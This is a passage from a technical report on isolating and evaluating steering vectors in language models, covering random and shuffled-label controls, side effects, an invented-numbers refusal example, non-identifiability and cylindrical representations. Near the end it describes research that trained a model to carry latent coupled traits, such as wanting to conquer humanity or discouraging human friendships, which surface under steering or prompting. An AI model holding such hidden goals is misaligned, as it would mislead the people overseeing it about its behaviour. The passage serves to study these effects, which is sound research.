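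*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared its steering vectors with 20 random vectors in models that diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. Several of the chosen vectors did no better than the random ones. This is evidence against isolation because it suggests that the improvement came from disturbing the model in any direction, rather than from the direction chosen. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.05, so a stricter test needs more random vectors.

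Shuffled-label vectors are a harder control. We keep the differences $d_i$ between paired examples but reverse each one with probability one half before averaging:

$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

Shuffling the labels keeps the prompts and procedure the same but scrambles which example is labelled as showing the behaviour. The resulting vector, $v_{\text{shuf}}$, may still point along the real vector, $v$. If every $d_i$ were identical, $v_{\text{shuf}}$ would be a multiple of $v$, and rescaling it to the length of $v$ would give exactly $v$ or $-v$.

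Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens. In Qwen3-14B, 25.3% of 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real anti-sycophancy vector. Four of them steered better than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. Using more pairs does not solve the problem, because the cosines spread out by roughly

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

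where $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels. Anyone using this control should therefore report the cosines along with the results. A shuffled vector that works as well as $v$ is bad news for isolation only if it points in a clearly different direction.

In Raj's experiments, random vectors, shuffled vectors and random vectors matched by KL divergence all had average effects near zero. This shows that the effect depends on the learned direction, but the direction could still be contaminated. The letter vector that Gao and colleagues found also outperformed random vectors, because few random directions steer the model towards the letter C.

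### Side effects, prompting and repetition

We should measure side effects on tasks that were not used to choose the coefficient. Raj's vectors lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10.2 points on average, even though the coefficient was chosen to keep losses on general knowledge, science and common-sense questions within three points. They also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 settings. Control questions whose answers should stay the same, like those used with AntiPaSTO, help detect narrower side effects. If $v'$ changes as many of these answers as $v$ when both have the same effect on the target, the cleaning has not improved isolation.

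Checking the cosine between two steering vectors cannot replace these tests. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the effect on another, 1,176 times. The cosine only weakly predicted the effect, with a rank correlation of 0.29, which fell to 0.04 when signs were ignored.

A prompting baseline applies the same tests to an unsteered model that has been instructed to show the behaviour. Prompting beat the steering methods on AxBench, so it may be the better choice in practice. The baseline also helps explain side effects. If asking for warmth makes a model more sycophantic, we should expect some sycophancy from a warmth vector too, even if the vector is uncontaminated.

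Finally, the comparison should be repeated with several random seeds. Computing a difference in means involves no random training, so for that method a new seed means a new sample of examples. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* repeated its method with another seed and recovered broadly similar concepts, but it found a different number of vectors, and they divided the concepts more or less finely. If the advantage of $v'$ over $v$ is small compared with the variation between seeds, we have no good evidence that the cleaning helped.

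### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we want a vector that makes a model refuse a certain kind of request. The raw vector has length 10. Projecting out the directions for "Sorry" and similar English words removes a part of length 3, leaving $\sqrt{100-9} \approx 9.5$, which we rescale to 10. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Condition (invented data) | Length | Refusals, English | Refusals, French | Needless apologies | Maths correct | Fluent replies |
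|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 80% | 98% |
| Raw vector | 10 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| Cleaned vector | 10 | 62% | 52% | 8% | 76% | 92% |
| Raw vector, best coefficient | 8 | 60% | 35% | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| Cleaned vector, best coefficient | 12 | 71% | 60% | 11% | 74% | 89% |
| Removed part | 3 | 24% | 19% | 9% | 79% | 97% |
| Removed part, lengthened | 10 | 45% | 20% | 75% | 62% | 60% |
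| Random, average of 100 | 10 | 21% | 19% | 2% | 78% | 95% |
| Shuffled, cosines between −0.3 and 0.3 | 10 | 24% | 21% | 3% | 77% | 94% |
| Prompting | – | 85% | 82% | 5% | 79% | 98% |

A "needless apology" is a reply that begins with an apology, given to a harmless question. The best coefficient is the one that produces the most refusals without lowering the maths score by more than six points.

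When both vectors are scaled to the same length, the raw vector raises the refusal rate by 50 percentage points in English and 22 in French, so 44% of its effect carries over to French. The cleaned vector raises it by 42 points in English and 34 in French, so 81% carries over. The cleaned vector also raises the rate of needless apologies by only 7 points, compared with 29 for the raw vector.

Cleaning changes what the vector does, as well as its strength. At the best coefficients, the cleaned vector raises English refusals by 51 points and apologies by 10, while the raw vector raises them by 40 and 17. When scaled up, the removed part makes the model apologise constantly and raises refusals by 25 points in English but only 2 in French. The removed part is mostly a direction for English apologies, which sometimes lead to refusals.

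Suppose we repeat this with five samples of training pairs, and the gap in French refusals between the cleaned and raw vectors averages 12 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is $6/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.7$ points, so the average gap is about 4.5 standard errors from zero.

The cleaning separated refusal from English apologies, but it did not remove every side effect. At length 10, the cleaned vector lowers the maths score by four points, compared with two for random vectors. Prompting does better in almost every column, so there is little practical reason to use the vector here, though this doesn't affect whether the direction has been isolated.

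Different results would have reversed the conclusion. If the cleaned vector had raised French refusals to only 25%, it would have kept 17% of its original effect and still depended heavily on English. If the removed part, once lengthened, had raised French refusals to 55%, the projection would have removed some of the refusal behaviour too.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Passing all these tests would still not show that $v'$ is the only direction for the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many vectors can have the same effect because later layers do not respond to every direction. For a small edit, the token scores $o$ change approximately linearly:

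$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the token scores. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so adding $v_0$ to the steering vector $v$ does not change the output. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the later layers use only the first two. The vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.20.

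The argument assumes that the edit is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, that some directions have no effect, and that those directions have no effect on any prompt we care about. The second assumption may hold only approximately, since the residual stream carries every direction forward and the unembedding normally distinguishes almost all of them. The third is needed because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may affect another.

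Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 94% of the activation space in Llama 3.1 8B and 86–88% in Qwen2.5-3B has no effect on behaviour. If that were right, about that share of a random perturbation's squared length would not affect the output. They inferred these figures from hidden states recorded on 200 prompts, by counting the directions with more than negligible variance and treating the rest as having no effect. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the remaining directions match the null space of the Jacobian.

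The estimate is doubtful for two reasons. First, 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions, so in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space this method would classify at least 95% of directions as having no effect, even if the model used them. The published percentages are lower, apparently because they use 1,000 as the divisor instead of the number of dimensions. Second, Guda's scrambling experiments showed that low variance does not reliably indicate low influence.

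The experiments better support a weaker claim, that different vectors can produce similar classifier scores. For five traits, such as formality and politeness, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and scored the text with classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, about what chance would give with 100 independent texts per condition. They also compared each trait's difference-in-means vector with its PCA vector. The cosines between the two ranged from $-0.54$ to 0.32, but the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

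So quite different vectors can have similar effects on a classifier's score. Two weak vectors would also pass this test, so it matters how far each one moved the score from its unsteered value. The first experiment added vectors of length 1, which may be short compared with the steering vector.

The added vectors do change the token scores. Adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the scores 85–105% as much as the steering vector had in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama. The researchers emphasise that this was less than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one, but we would expect that even if the two vectors had equally large, unrelated effects. Adding one vector would then move the scores by 1 unit, while replacing one with the other would move them by $\sqrt{2}$, giving a ratio of 0.71. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

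Despite this limit, we can measure a vector's effects on a given set of prompts, test whether those effects depend on a particular component, and tell two vectors apart if any of their measured effects differ. Under the linear approximation, the shortest vector with the same effect as $v$ on a given prompt is unique and equals $J^{+}Jv$, where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$.

A component of a steering vector that has no effect on the output is harmless when steering, but it distorts measurements made by projecting hidden states onto the vector. For example, projecting onto $(1, 0, 5)$ would mostly measure the third coordinate, even though steering with that vector affects the output only through the first.

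### What predicts whether steering works

Some failures are predictable before any steering. The link that Braun found between reliable steering and similar individual differences $d_i$ rests on a simple measure of how well they agree with the steering vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(d_i, v)$$

If the difference vectors all have the same length and their average cosine with each other is 0.25, their average cosine with the mean difference is about $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. In Braun's tests, steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

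Measuring agreement and checking that the vector is stable both take little compute. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. But a token difference shared by every pair raises both agreement and stability, so neither shows that the vector is isolated. Agreement is also close to the quantity $A$ in the shuffled-label control, so shuffled vectors probably resemble the real one most often for the behaviours that steer most reliably.

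Braun used a single model, and results can vary a lot between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, function vectors, adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads and inserts the sum into the residual stream. Another, task vectors, replaces a hidden state with one from a prompt that demonstrates the task. The tasks included finding antonyms and translating words.

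The researchers counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors reached this threshold in 20% of model-task combinations with their default settings, and in 52% after a search over settings. Task vectors reached it in 35%. None of the architectural differences the researchers examined explained the pattern. Neither method takes a difference in means, so the percentages may not apply to methods that do, but they are a good reason to test a cleaning method on several model families.

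### When the rest of the vector matters

All the methods in this report try to keep one part of a vector and discard the rest. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the discarded part can affect whether steering works. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents more than $d$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

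On their account, each input has its own axis, which runs from its current state to a state that expresses the concept in fluent text. A steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder the production of the concept, depending on its direction. The name comes from picturing the axis as the centre of a cylinder.

To test this, the researchers estimated the axis for each test input by comparing its hidden state with the state for the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. They then shrank the part of the steering vector at right angles to the axis:

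$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + (1-\rho)\,v_\perp$$

As $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1, the concept appeared only at higher steering coefficients, but the output also stayed coherent for longer. The output was most stable when the off-axis component, $v_\perp$, was removed completely. This component therefore contributed to both the intended effect and the loss of coherence.

However, shrinking $v_\perp$ also shortens the vector, which would delay both effects even if the direction stayed the same. If $v$ had a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, removing $v_\perp$ would leave a vector 30% as long. Comparing the vectors at equal length, or at equal coherence, would show how much of the result comes from the change in direction. The estimated axis may also miss part of the concept, in which case $v_\perp$ would contain some of what we want to keep.

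A second finding is harder to attribute to length. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between how similar two inputs' axes are and how similar the strengths are at which the same steering vector starts working on them (the correlation was $-0.034$). Even a well-isolated vector may therefore work on one input and fail on another that looks similar, so reports of average results should include the share of inputs on which steering fails.

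Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Behavioral Couplings* that cleaning a vector may not be enough. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third likes owls and acacia trees. After training, the model showed neither trait by default.

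The researchers then computed a difference in means for the first trait and steered with it. The second trait appeared too. To find out whether the two steering directions simply overlapped, they projected the second trait's direction out of the first trait's vector and steered again:

| Character | Second trait, original vector | Second trait, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Owls and acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
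| Quantum mechanics and conquest | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | 70% | 60% |

The first trait still reached 100% in every case. Each percentage for the second trait is the highest found across many layers and coefficients, and with only ten test questions per trait, the small differences between columns probably mean little. But the second trait clearly still appeared after the projection. In the model without the special training, steering towards the first trait never produced the second.

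A single projection removes only the overlap at the layer where we steer. Later layers can still compute the second trait from the first, just as they restored missing concepts in the Jacobian-lens experiments. Projecting out a direction that accounts for those layers might work better, but Hahm and colleagues did not try this.

Prompting for the first trait also brought out the second, at rates of 45–56%, although the prompts never mentioned it, so the link did not depend on the steering vector. A side effect can therefore come from what the model has learned about the behaviour, and removing the side effect may then require changing the model. When Hahm and colleagues trained the model against the second trait beforehand, later fine-tuning on the first trait no longer produced the second. They created these links deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common such links are in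 ordinary models.
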